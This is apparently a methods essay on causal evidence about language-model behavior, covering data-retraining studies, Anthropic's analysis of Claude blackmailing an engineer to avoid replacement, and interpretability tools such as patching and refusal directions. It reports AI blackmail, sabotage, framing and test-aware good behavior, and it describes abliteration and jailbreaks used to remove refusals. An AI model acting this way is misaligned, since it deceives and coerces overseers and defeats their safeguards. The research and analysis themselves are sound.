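The paper gives standard errors of at most about 2 points for the rates in the table. These come from asking each model every question in eight formats (four wordings, each with the two options in both orders). They show how much the answers depend on the format, but not how much they would vary between training runs, because each condition had only one run. Tice and colleagues say they couldn't afford more, since each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and cost about $35,000. Five runs of each of the four conditions would have cost about $700,000.

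Measuring one patient's blood pressure eight times gives a precise figure for that patient, but it does not show what a drug does to patients in general. In a retraining experiment, a training run corresponds to a patient. If runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of σ, and each condition has n runs, then

standard error of the difference between two conditions = σ√(2/n)

This formula doesn't include the number of questions or prompt formats, because asking one model more questions can't reduce the variation between models.

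Suppose the standard deviation between runs, σ, is 5 points. With one run per condition, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 points, so a difference would have to exceed about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The 36-point effect of the remedy is well above that threshold, the 14-point effect of the filter is borderline, and the 6-point effect of the misaligned documents is below it. With five runs per condition, the threshold would be about 6 points. But σ = 5 is only a guess, because nobody can estimate the variation between runs from a single run. The paper cites other work suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds. If that holds for these questions, the filter's effect is probably real.

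The researchers also trained related models, which partly replicate the result. Three models received misaligned documents at different stages of training and chose the misaligned action on 51%, 67% and 74% of the article questions. Six received aligned documents, with or without the filter, and chose it on between 1% and 9%. Some of these models share a pretraining run, so they are not fully independent, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. The related models give less support for an effect of the filter. Among three pairs of models trained on aligned documents, the filtered model had the lower rate in two pairs and the higher rate in one.

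### What else did the filter change?

The keyword filter removed any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "transformer," and any that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous" or "kills." Tice and colleagues designed it to miss as little as possible and accepted that it would remove many harmless documents. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, including technical articles and news about military robots. The team replaced the removed documents with repeated copies of documents that had passed the filter.

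The filtered model therefore trained on fewer stories about misaligned AIs, but also on less neutral writing about AI and more repeated text. Any of these changes could have affected its answers. The study has no comparison model trained with a placebo filter, which would help separate their effects. For example, researchers could remove 9.3% of the documents at random, or all the documents about another technical subject, and fill the gaps in the same way.

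The baseline, a pretrained checkpoint that Tice and colleagues reused from an earlier project, also had the strongest tendency among their models to choose an option because of its position. A model that always picked the first option would get a misalignment rate of exactly 50%, because every question appears in both orders. So poor handling of multiple-choice questions may account for some of the baseline's 45%, and better handling for some of the fall to 31%. But a model that knew too little about AI to understand the questions would also score closer to 50%, so ignorance is not a good explanation for the filtered model's lower rate.

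### When the model trains on the data

Companies post-train models before releasing them, so Tice and colleagues next gave all the models the same post-training. They fine-tuned them on about two million conversations and then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. On the article questions, with no system prompt, the baseline chose the misaligned action 35% of the time, the filtered model 31% and the model with aligned documents 13%. The model with misaligned documents chose it 27% of the time, less often than the baseline. The order was the same on the held-out questions.

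The result reversed when the misaligned documents appeared only late in training. Models that received them during midtraining, or in a short extra stage afterward, had rates of 45% and 46% after post-training. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. This is plausible, but each condition had only one run, so the reversal could also be partly due to chance.

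These models also show why the effect of dose is hard to measure. The model that received misaligned documents throughout training processed about 5.5 billion tokens of them, and its misalignment rate before post-training was 51%. The model that received them only in the extra stage processed 0.5 billion, and its rate was 74%. Plotting these rates against token counts would suggest that more of the suspected cause produces less of the behavior, but the timing also differed. A proper dose-response experiment would vary the amount while keeping the timing the same, for instance by mixing in documents at 0%, 0.25%, 1% and 4% throughout midtraining. It would also use placebo documents to keep the total amount of text constant.

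### A replication with a revealing control

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated part of the experiment with a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. One version trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents, another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

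On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences than in the original study. The effect faded as the tests became less similar to the documents. On five of seven chat tests, the version trained on aligned documents scored about the same as the one trained on misaligned documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

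The version trained on aligned documents and the version trained on misaligned documents both scored at least as well on every chat test as the version trained on neither. This suggests that the good behavior in the aligned documents was not responsible for that version's scores. Without the misaligned documents as a control, the remedy would have seemed to work. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made the topic of alignment more salient to the model. Ideally, the experiment would also have included a version trained on the same amount of text about something else, to separate the effect of the topic from that of extra training.

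This replication did not include the filter, and each condition again had only one run, so it leaves open whether naturally occurring text about AI makes models misaligned.

### Why did Claude blackmail people?

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 would often try to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario in which the company planned to replace it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the company's later explanation. They considered three hypotheses:

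- Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behavior.
- Training for other purposes, such as improving Claude's capabilities, had generalized badly.
- Safety training had left a gap, and in situations it did not cover, Claude fell back on habits from pretraining.

They now believe the blackmail was largely due to a gap between Claude 4's safety training and the test scenario. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail scenario Claude acted as an agent and could send emails.

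A cause is harder to distinguish from a remedy when the proposed cause is a gap in training. If a building without sprinklers burns down, the lack of sprinklers may be a cause, because sprinklers would have saved it. Installing them in similar buildings tests that claim, but it doesn't show what started the fire. Similarly, adding better safety training can test whether its absence contributed to the blackmail, but it doesn't show where the tendency to blackmail came from.

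Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could do something unethical to achieve its goal but doesn't. The rate of misaligned behavior, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, such as to be transparent and respect rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant in these transcripts was more likely to explain its ethical reasoning, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when repeated with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

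These results support the claim that better safety training would have prevented most of the behavior. They give less support to the idea that what the safety training lacked was examples of agents. Training on thousands of examples of an agent behaving well in very similar situations had only a small effect. A much smaller set of ordinary chats, in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, worked about as well as the best agent transcripts. In a more direct test, adding tool descriptions to existing safety-training chats without changing the users' requests produced a small but significant improvement. The gap in the safety training may have had more to do with ethical reasoning than with tools.

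Another test changed the name of the AI in a research-sabotage scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, though its rate was still quite high under its own name. This suggests that safety training had become partly attached to the character called Claude, which fits the hypothesis of a gap. But the test changed only the prompt, so it does not identify which pretraining text the model learned from about how other AIs behave.

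The case against the other two hypotheses is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues argue that neither can be the source, because improvements in alignment persisted through reinforcement learning, and even the baseline model became more aligned. But they ran this reinforcement learning on a smaller model, using only environments that target harmlessness. If training for coding or some other ability had encouraged blackmail in Claude 4, this experiment would probably not have detected it. A direct test would be to retrain a model with and without the suspected environments. The post describes such comparisons as part of Anthropic's normal process but does not report one for blackmail.

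### From a gap in training to "evil AI" stories

The technical post says that Claude "most likely learned" its expectations about AI behavior from science fiction. Anthropic's public statement was shorter and gave the idea more prominence. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes the company as believing that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." The Next Web (2026) dropped the hedge and wrote that "Claude did what the stories said it would do."

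The company tested whether better safety training reduces blackmail, and inferred that the behavior came from stories about evil AIs. The main evidence for that inference is the effect of another remedy. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

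This is some evidence for the inference, because it shows that documents can influence blackmail even when they don't demonstrate the right answer. If they had made no difference, it would have been harder to believe that science fiction caused the behavior. However, stories about admirable AIs could also counteract a tendency that came from somewhere else. The scenario gives the model a threat, a secret and a deadline, and pretraining text contains plenty of *human* characters, in thrillers for example, who resort to blackmail in such situations. A model that learned blackmail from them might also behave better after training on the stories about AIs.

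In their first experiment with stories, Kutasov and colleagues compared the model with one that skipped the documents. The chat tests in OpenAI's replication show why that comparison can mislead. One of those tests used a version of the same blackmail scenario, and it is the closest thing to an addition experiment on this question. The model trained on aligned documents scored best, but the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs did at least as well as the one trained on neither. OpenAI lists blackmail among the tests where the extra documents made a substantial difference. In that one run, adding text about misbehaving AIs did not increase blackmail and may have reduced it. This does not refute Anthropic's account, because the model had already trained on ordinary web text, which presumably included many such stories, and it had no safety training for them to undermine.

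Tice and colleagues ran the closest removal experiment by filtering training data. Their result makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but the filter removed neutral text as well as alarming stories, and the test used multiple-choice questions rather than a blackmail scenario. After post-training, the filtered and unfiltered models differed by only 4 points without a system prompt.

Anthropic could test the account directly by pretraining several models with stories about hostile AIs and several with those stories replaced by similar ones about hostile humans. It would then give each model Claude 4's original safety training and run the blackmail test. Like OpenAI's explanation of the goblins, the account is a reasonable hypothesis about where a behavior came from, and a retraining experiment could show that it is wrong.

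### Blinding the judge and the model

In a good drug trial, neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who received the drug. Retraining experiments need similar precautions, especially if another language model grades the replies.

Even if the judge isn't told which model wrote a reply, the reply itself may reveal it. A model trained on documents about Claude's constitution may repeat their phrases. If the judge learned to rate those phrases highly, it might score the model on its vocabulary rather than its behavior. Researchers can check for this by rewriting a sample of replies in a neutral style and grading them again. The problem is smaller when the judge looks for a concrete action, such as sending a threatening email, than when it rates how ethical a reply is overall.

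Researchers also make judgments when they choose prompts, exclude faulty replies and decide which checkpoint to report, and they may judge differently if they know which result they want. Fixing these choices in advance helps, as does basing them on something other than the outcome. For example, Tice and colleagues chose prompt formats that reduced the models' preference for one answer position, a criterion that does not involve how misaligned the answers were.

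Blinding the model is harder, because documents about AI safety tests may teach it to recognize such a test and behave well only while the test lasts. OpenAI lists this possibility as something future work should control for. Kutasov and colleagues took one useful precaution by using models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. The scenario couldn't have been in their pretraining data, although the models might still have recognized it as artificial.

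### Do results from small models carry over to large ones?

Researchers who experiment on small models often assume that the results carry over to large ones. König and colleagues call this a question of external validity, meaning whether a real effect in one training recipe also occurs in another. They stress that training more small models cannot answer it, so someone has to check the prediction on a larger model.

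Such predictions have worked best for pretraining loss. In one case, developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Predictions are less reliable when the training recipe changes as well as the model size.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web dataset, one with fewer duplicates. With a common learning rate, the model did better when trained on the version with more duplicates. With a slightly higher rate, it did better when trained on the other version. Each comparison used three seeds, so the reversal was not just an accident of one run.

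A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. After one training step with learning rate η, the loss on a test text changes by approximately

change in loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²c

Here a measures how well the step's direction suits the test text, and c measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and c = 6, while dataset B has a = 0.8 and c = 2. At η = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0097 with A and 0.0079 with B, so A looks better. At η = 0.2, it falls by 0.08 with A and 0.12 with B, so B looks better.

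When η is very small, the curvature term almost disappears and the ranking becomes stable. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate far below the usual one. They ranked 23 datasets this way and also ranked them using a model with a billion parameters, whose settings they tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between the two was above 0.95.

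This is encouraging for developers who want to choose the best dataset, but less helpful for explaining a behavior. The method predicts which dataset gives the lowest loss after tuning, whereas a causal claim concerns the settings the developer actually used. The larger model was also tiny by current standards, and low loss on general text is a different outcome from flattery or blackmail. A model with 125 million parameters cannot understand a chain of emails and work out whom to threaten, so its blackmail rate would be zero whichever dataset was removed from its training. König and colleagues make the general point that experiments on small models can't provide evidence about a behavior that appears only above a certain size.

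The effect of model size is also hard to isolate when a replication changes other things. OpenAI used a different model from Tice and colleagues, but it also used fewer documents, did not mix them with other text, and replaced the original post-training with training in reasoning. Any of these differences could explain why the effects were smaller. A clearer test would be to train models of perhaps 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters with the same recipe, use them to predict the effect in a larger model, and train that model to check.

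The usual alternative is to keep the large model and fine-tune it on the suspected documents, which takes less compute than pretraining it again with them. König and colleagues warn that this may measure a different effect. For example, fine-tuning experiments tend to overestimate how much private information a model leaks, because the model typically processes the same text several times, whereas in pretraining it may process the text only once and soon forget it.

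When misaligned documents are added during training can even reverse the direction of their effect. Adding them in a short stage at the end, as a fine-tuning experiment would, raised the misalignment rate after post-training from 35% to 46%. Adding them throughout pretraining and midtraining lowered it from 35% to 27%. If these single runs are representative, a researcher who used the fine-tuning experiment to predict the effect of adding the documents throughout would have got the direction wrong.

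## What do probing, ablation, patching and steering each show?

A retraining experiment can show that some data changed a behavior without showing how the finished model produces that behavior. To find out how, researchers keep the weights fixed and study the activations. Probing reads the activations, while ablation, patching and steering change them to see how the output responds.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. For every token in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads add information from other tokens to these numbers, and then a block of neurons called an MLP adds its output. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the final list.

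### Four procedures on one direction

Refusal is a well-studied example. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) start with 32 prompts that a model should refuse and 32 that it should answer. They record the residual stream at one token near the end of each prompt, average the activations within each set, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction r. For any activation h, the projection h·r measures how far h lies along that direction.

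To probe for refusal, a researcher trains a simple classifier on recorded activations and checks how well it predicts whether the model will refuse new prompts. To ablate the direction, the researcher sets the activations' projection onto it to zero while the model runs. Patching replaces that projection with one recorded from another prompt, and steering adds a chosen amount, α, of the direction to the activations. After any of these changes, the researcher measures how often the model refuses.

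Suppose that moving h by one unit along r changes the log-odds of refusal, ln(p/(1 − p)), by s. Then, for small changes:

| Method | New activation | Change in log-odds | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | h (unchanged) | 0 | Do activations differ between refused and answered prompts? |
| Ablation | h − (h·r)r | −s(h·r) | Does the refusal depend on what h contains along r? |
| Patching from h′ | h + (h′·r − h·r)r | s(h′·r − h·r) | Would the reply change if this part came from the other prompt? |
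| Steering | h + αr | sα | Can a push along r cause refusal? |

The results depend on how much activations vary along r and on s, how strongly the output responds to r. A probe detects only the variation, and steering tests only the response. Patching can have an effect only if both are present. Ablation also depends on the response, but it can have an effect even when the projection onto r is the same on every prompt, as long as that projection is not zero.

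In an invented example, the projection averages 6 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and s is 0.5. Ablation lowers the log-odds by 3 on a typical harmful prompt, reducing the chance of refusal from 88% to 27%. Patching a projection of 6 into a harmless prompt raises the chance from 2% to 27%. Steering with α = 20 raises it above 99%, although no natural prompt would push the model that far. If s were 0, the probe would work just as well, but none of the interventions would change the chance of refusal. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the behavior.

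### What to put in place of the removed part

To ablate a direction, a neuron or a whole attention head, researchers must choose a replacement value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the average over a set of prompts, and resampling ablation uses the value from another randomly chosen prompt.

The choice of replacement value changes what an ablation measures. Suppose a component's activation is 9 on harmless prompts and 11 on harmful ones. Zero ablation removes all 11 units on a harmful prompt, but only 2 of them distinguish it from a harmless one. Later layers may use the other 9 for unrelated purposes, so a drop in refusals might only mean that the model has stopped working properly. Mean ablation sets the value to 10, which removes the difference between prompts and keeps most of what they share.

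However, the component may never produce a 10 in normal use. Resampling always gives a value that does occur, here 9 or 11. If half the prompts in the pool are harmful, a harmful prompt will receive another harmful prompt's value about half the time, and nothing will change. Researchers therefore have to average over many draws, and the result depends on the mix of prompts in the pool. Joad and colleagues' formula for ablating a direction is a form of zero ablation.

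### Patching in both directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses landmarks to explain patching. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

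A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, and the two results need not agree. Suppose that two attention heads each signal that a request is harmful. In one model either signal is enough to cause refusal, and in another model both are necessary. Patching a single head gives these results:

| | One head from the harmful prompt into the harmless run | One head from the harmless prompt into the harmful run |
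|---|---|---|
| Either signal is enough | The model refuses | The model still refuses |
| Both are necessary | The model still complies | The model complies |

Patching the head's activation from the harmful prompt into a run on the harmless prompt tests whether that activation is sufficient for refusal. The reverse patch tests whether it is necessary. A researcher who patched in only one direction would miss the head in one of these models, even though it carries the same signal in both.

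### Is there a single refusal direction?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal. *Minionese* (2026) recounts that ablating this direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it made models refuse harmless ones. Users of open models soon used the ablation to remove refusals, a practice known as abliteration.

These interventions are much better evidence than a probe, but they do not show that the direction is unique. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of directions that all control refusal and found cone-shaped sets with up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

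Geometry explains part of this. If w is the direction that raises refusal most steeply, then adding α of any direction v changes the log-odds by about α(w·v). A direction at 60 degrees to w therefore needs twice the strength to have the same effect as w. Many directions can cause refusal at high enough strength, so successful steering is weak evidence that a particular direction is special.

Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks the model cannot perform. The cosine similarity between pairs was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet steering along each direction had nearly the same effect. At the reported strengths, Google's Gemma 2 refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones with every direction.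 Refusal rates this high could hide differences between directions, but the researchers found a similar pattern at lower strengths. The style of refusal did differ, with one direction producing remarks about not being human and another producing warnings about illegality.

Ablation distinguished the directions better. Removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. On a pooled set of prompts that the models had originally refused, removing any one category's direction from Gemma ended at most 14% of refusals. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories ended 81% in Gemma, 70% in a Llama model and 87% in a Qwen model. Removing the safety direction from Gemma ended only 1.8% of refusals on the pooled set, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety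 refusals. The size of an ablation effect evidently depends a lot on the test set.

A direction that separates refused prompts from harmless ones could also represent either harmfulness or refusal, because the prompts that models refuse are usually harmful. *Minionese* describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who used jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) to separate the two. They extracted a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

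Intervening on one direction can remove most refusals in several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Different kinds of refusal do seem to share a large component, but the evidence no longer supports calling this direction the only refusal direction.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of candidates

The method above requires researchers to choose a concept first and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that proposes features without being told what to look for. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give its basic form. The autoencoder turns an activation h into a long list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as

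ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant and each dⱼ is a learned feature direction. Training minimizes the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty for using many features.

This objective doesn't refer to the model's behavior, so the features are only candidate causes. Joad and colleagues ranked them by how often each was active on harmful prompts that the model refused, minus how often it was active on harmless prompts that it answered. A feature active on 90% of the refused prompts and 5% of the others would score 0.85. This ranking, like a probe, measures association. They averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked features and steered the model with that average. Refusals rose for both harmful and harmless prompts, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

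Some of the features were active across most kinds of refusal, and others only for particular topics or styles. Such different directions may have such similar effects because they are different mixtures of the same few features.

An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly, which complicates ablation. If a researcher sets a feature's coefficient to zero and feeds the rebuilt activation into the model, the model loses both the feature and everything that the autoencoder failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the edited difference to the original activation:

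h′ = h + (new zⱼ − old zⱼ)dⱼ

When Joad and colleagues ablate features, they use the reconstructed activation instead of the original. Running the model on the reconstruction with no features ablated would show how much of the effect comes from reconstruction error.

### What each method assumes

Editing a model shows how the edited model behaves. To conclude that the same feature or component produces the behavior in normal use, researchers need identification assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists these assumptions by method. One of its categories, causal abstraction, means matching parts of a network to the variables of a simpler causal model.

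| Method | Identification assumptions |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The tested components include every causal pathway. The patch does not activate a pathway that is normally dormant. The measured outcome reflects the property in the claim. |
| Sparse autoencoders | The learned features are the ones the model really uses. They do not split into simpler features. Each represents one concept. Together they include every feature that affects the behavior. |
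| Causal abstraction | The match between network and causal model holds under intervention. The search finds real matches and not statistical artifacts. |
| Probing with ablation | A few neurons or directions hold the relevant information. Ablation removes all of it. The change in behavior reflects the concept being tested. |

Claiming only that a concept is decodable requires almost none of these assumptions. Lin and Liu give no separate list of assumptions for steering, but they link the use of autoencoder features for steering to the assumption that the features are the model's own. Steering also requires that the model respond to an artificial change in its activations as it does to natural variation.

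Researchers have tested some of the assumptions for autoencoders, with discouraging results. Lin and Liu report that Leask and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. Many of the larger one's features also broke down into combinations of simpler ones. The list of features therefore depends on the size the researcher chose, so failing to find a "flattery feature" in one autoencoder is poor evidence that the model lacks one.

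If adding a direction makes a model refuse, that result holds no matter where the direction came from. Lin and Liu conclude that attributing behavior to individual features is unjustified if there is no single correct set of features, which seems too strong. The lack of such a set would undermine only the further claim that the direction is one of the model's natural parts.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

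Makelov and colleagues showed how a patch can succeed by using a pathway that the model normally leaves alone. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit does the copying. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

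The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) points equally along the first two units. When it is patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the projections are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the output for an input of 5. The patch succeeds even though the network never copies anything through those two units. Of the two, only the first varies with the input and only the second affects the output, so patching either one alone would leave the output unchanged.

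The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2. They used sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go to a store and John then gives something to the other person. The sentence stops just before the final name, which the model should fill in as "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name comes first, and that later heads use the signal. It had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that MLP with distributed alignment search, a method that learns the direction whose patch best produces a desired output. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% would erase it:

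| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The learned direction in the MLP had a large effect, but copying the entire MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. Most of the direction's effect also vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. They regard the direction in the residual stream as genuine because its effect mostly survived the same removal and further experiments supported its role.

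Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may include a disconnected part. In the toy network, even the third unit has one. When they remove it and patch what remains, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the unit that does the copying fails the test. They also think the search that changed 4.2% of answers failed, because their own searches have reached about 85% on another task.

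The toy calculation is less decisive than it looks because it leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1, and rescaling that direction to length 1 before patching brings the output back to 5. The same is true of the illusory direction, so the two can't be distinguished by a test with only one output. The objection to the 4.2% is stronger, but several components may contribute to the same behavior. If so, one of them could shift the model's preference substantially without changing many answers.

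Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a clearer way to judge such results. Let Δ be the difference between the two prompts' activations and w the direction of steepest response. If d₁, d₂ and so on are perpendicular directions that together span the whole activation, then for small changes

effect of patching everything = w·Δ = Σ (w·dᵢ)(Δ·dᵢ)

Each term is the effect of patching one direction. Patching part of a component can have a larger effect than patching all of it only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In GPT-2's MLP, the learned direction contributed about 47 points and the whole MLP −8, so the rest must have contributed roughly −55. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that these could be two real effects that normally cancel, but find it implausible that such pairs exist in so many layers. Either way, patching the whole MLP does not change the answer the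 way patching the learned direction does. The experiment shows that the direction can change the answer, but not that GPT-2 normally uses it to convey the order of the names.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute many of these excesses to how researchers train the direction. A common training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so the search finds directions whose effects the rest of the activation would normally offset. In a test with movie reviews, patching a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input mostly removed the excess across fourteen models. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation alongside any learned patch. By that comparison, even the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream is somewhat inflated, with an effect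 of 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

### Steering beyond the normal range

Steering at high strength can show that a feature is able to drive a behavior, but it doesn't establish that the feature drives that behavior in normal use. Toxicology studies that give rats very high doses of a chemical have the same limitation. A positive result shows that the chemical can cause cancer, but doesn't establish that the traces in food cause any cancers in people.

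Suppose that a feature averages 1 on prompts where a model gives plain answers and 2 on prompts where it flatters the user. Adding 20 units to the feature makes the model flatter everyone, but adding 1 unit, the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt, raises the flattery rate by only 2 percentage points. The 20-unit result shows that the feature can cause flattery, but the 1-unit result suggests that the natural difference accounts for only about 2 points, so most of the model's ordinary flattery probably has some other source.

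A steering vector can also have a different kind of effect at a different strength, so a test at one strength doesn't establish what the direction means at another. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model toward one task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so ordinary ones may be more predictable.

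Researchers can reduce the risk of creating unnatural activations by measuring the normal range of activations along a direction and staying within it. But a change within that range can still produce a combination of values that never normally occurs. In the toy network, the patch set the dormant unit to 2, although it stays at 0 for every input. Ablation carries the same risk, since removing part of an activation may make it as unnatural as adding too much.

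### Neurons or learned features?

All these methods require choosing what to read or change. One option is a single MLP neuron, which computes a number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. For years, many researchers avoided studying individual neurons because the same neuron often responds to apparently unrelated inputs. A popular explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers hoped autoencoders would separate those concepts.

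In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was mostly a mistake. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

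In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized parts of another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, however, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated roles. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

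*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, supports part of this view. Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they contribute to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at the same time* in about 1% of cases or fewer. This does not rule out a neuron that contributes unrelated concepts in different contexts.

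Critics have focused on scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Explaining one reply from a large model may therefore involve far more active neurons, even if each is easier to understand.

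Neurons and directions may both be useful units of analysis. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to be packed together in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Refusal directions are in the residual stream, so they would still be needed even if each neuron represented a single concept. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

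Neurons are useful for testing causal claims because they are part of the model. Researchers can switch one off without introducing reconstruction error, and two teams studying the same model will have the same list of neurons. But a single neuron, even one that is easy to interpret, may be too small a unit to explain a given behavior. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and a habit such as refusal may be spread at least as widely. Whichever unit researchers choose, its description is a hypothesis about what it does, and they still have to intervene on it to learn whether it affects the behavior.

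## Which controls must an internal intervention pass?

Almost any edit to a model's activations changes its output a little, so an effect is weak evidence until researchers know what an irrelevant edit would have done. Brain imaging has a famous example of a missing safeguard. In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a study in which they put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling.

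The scanner measured a signal related to blood oxygen in many tiny volumes called voxels. For each voxel, the researchers tested whether the signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods, using a threshold that chance would pass 0.1% of the time. Some voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and spine passed. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so chance should produce about 130 false positives. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. About a quarter of the studies they checked from the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made no such correction.

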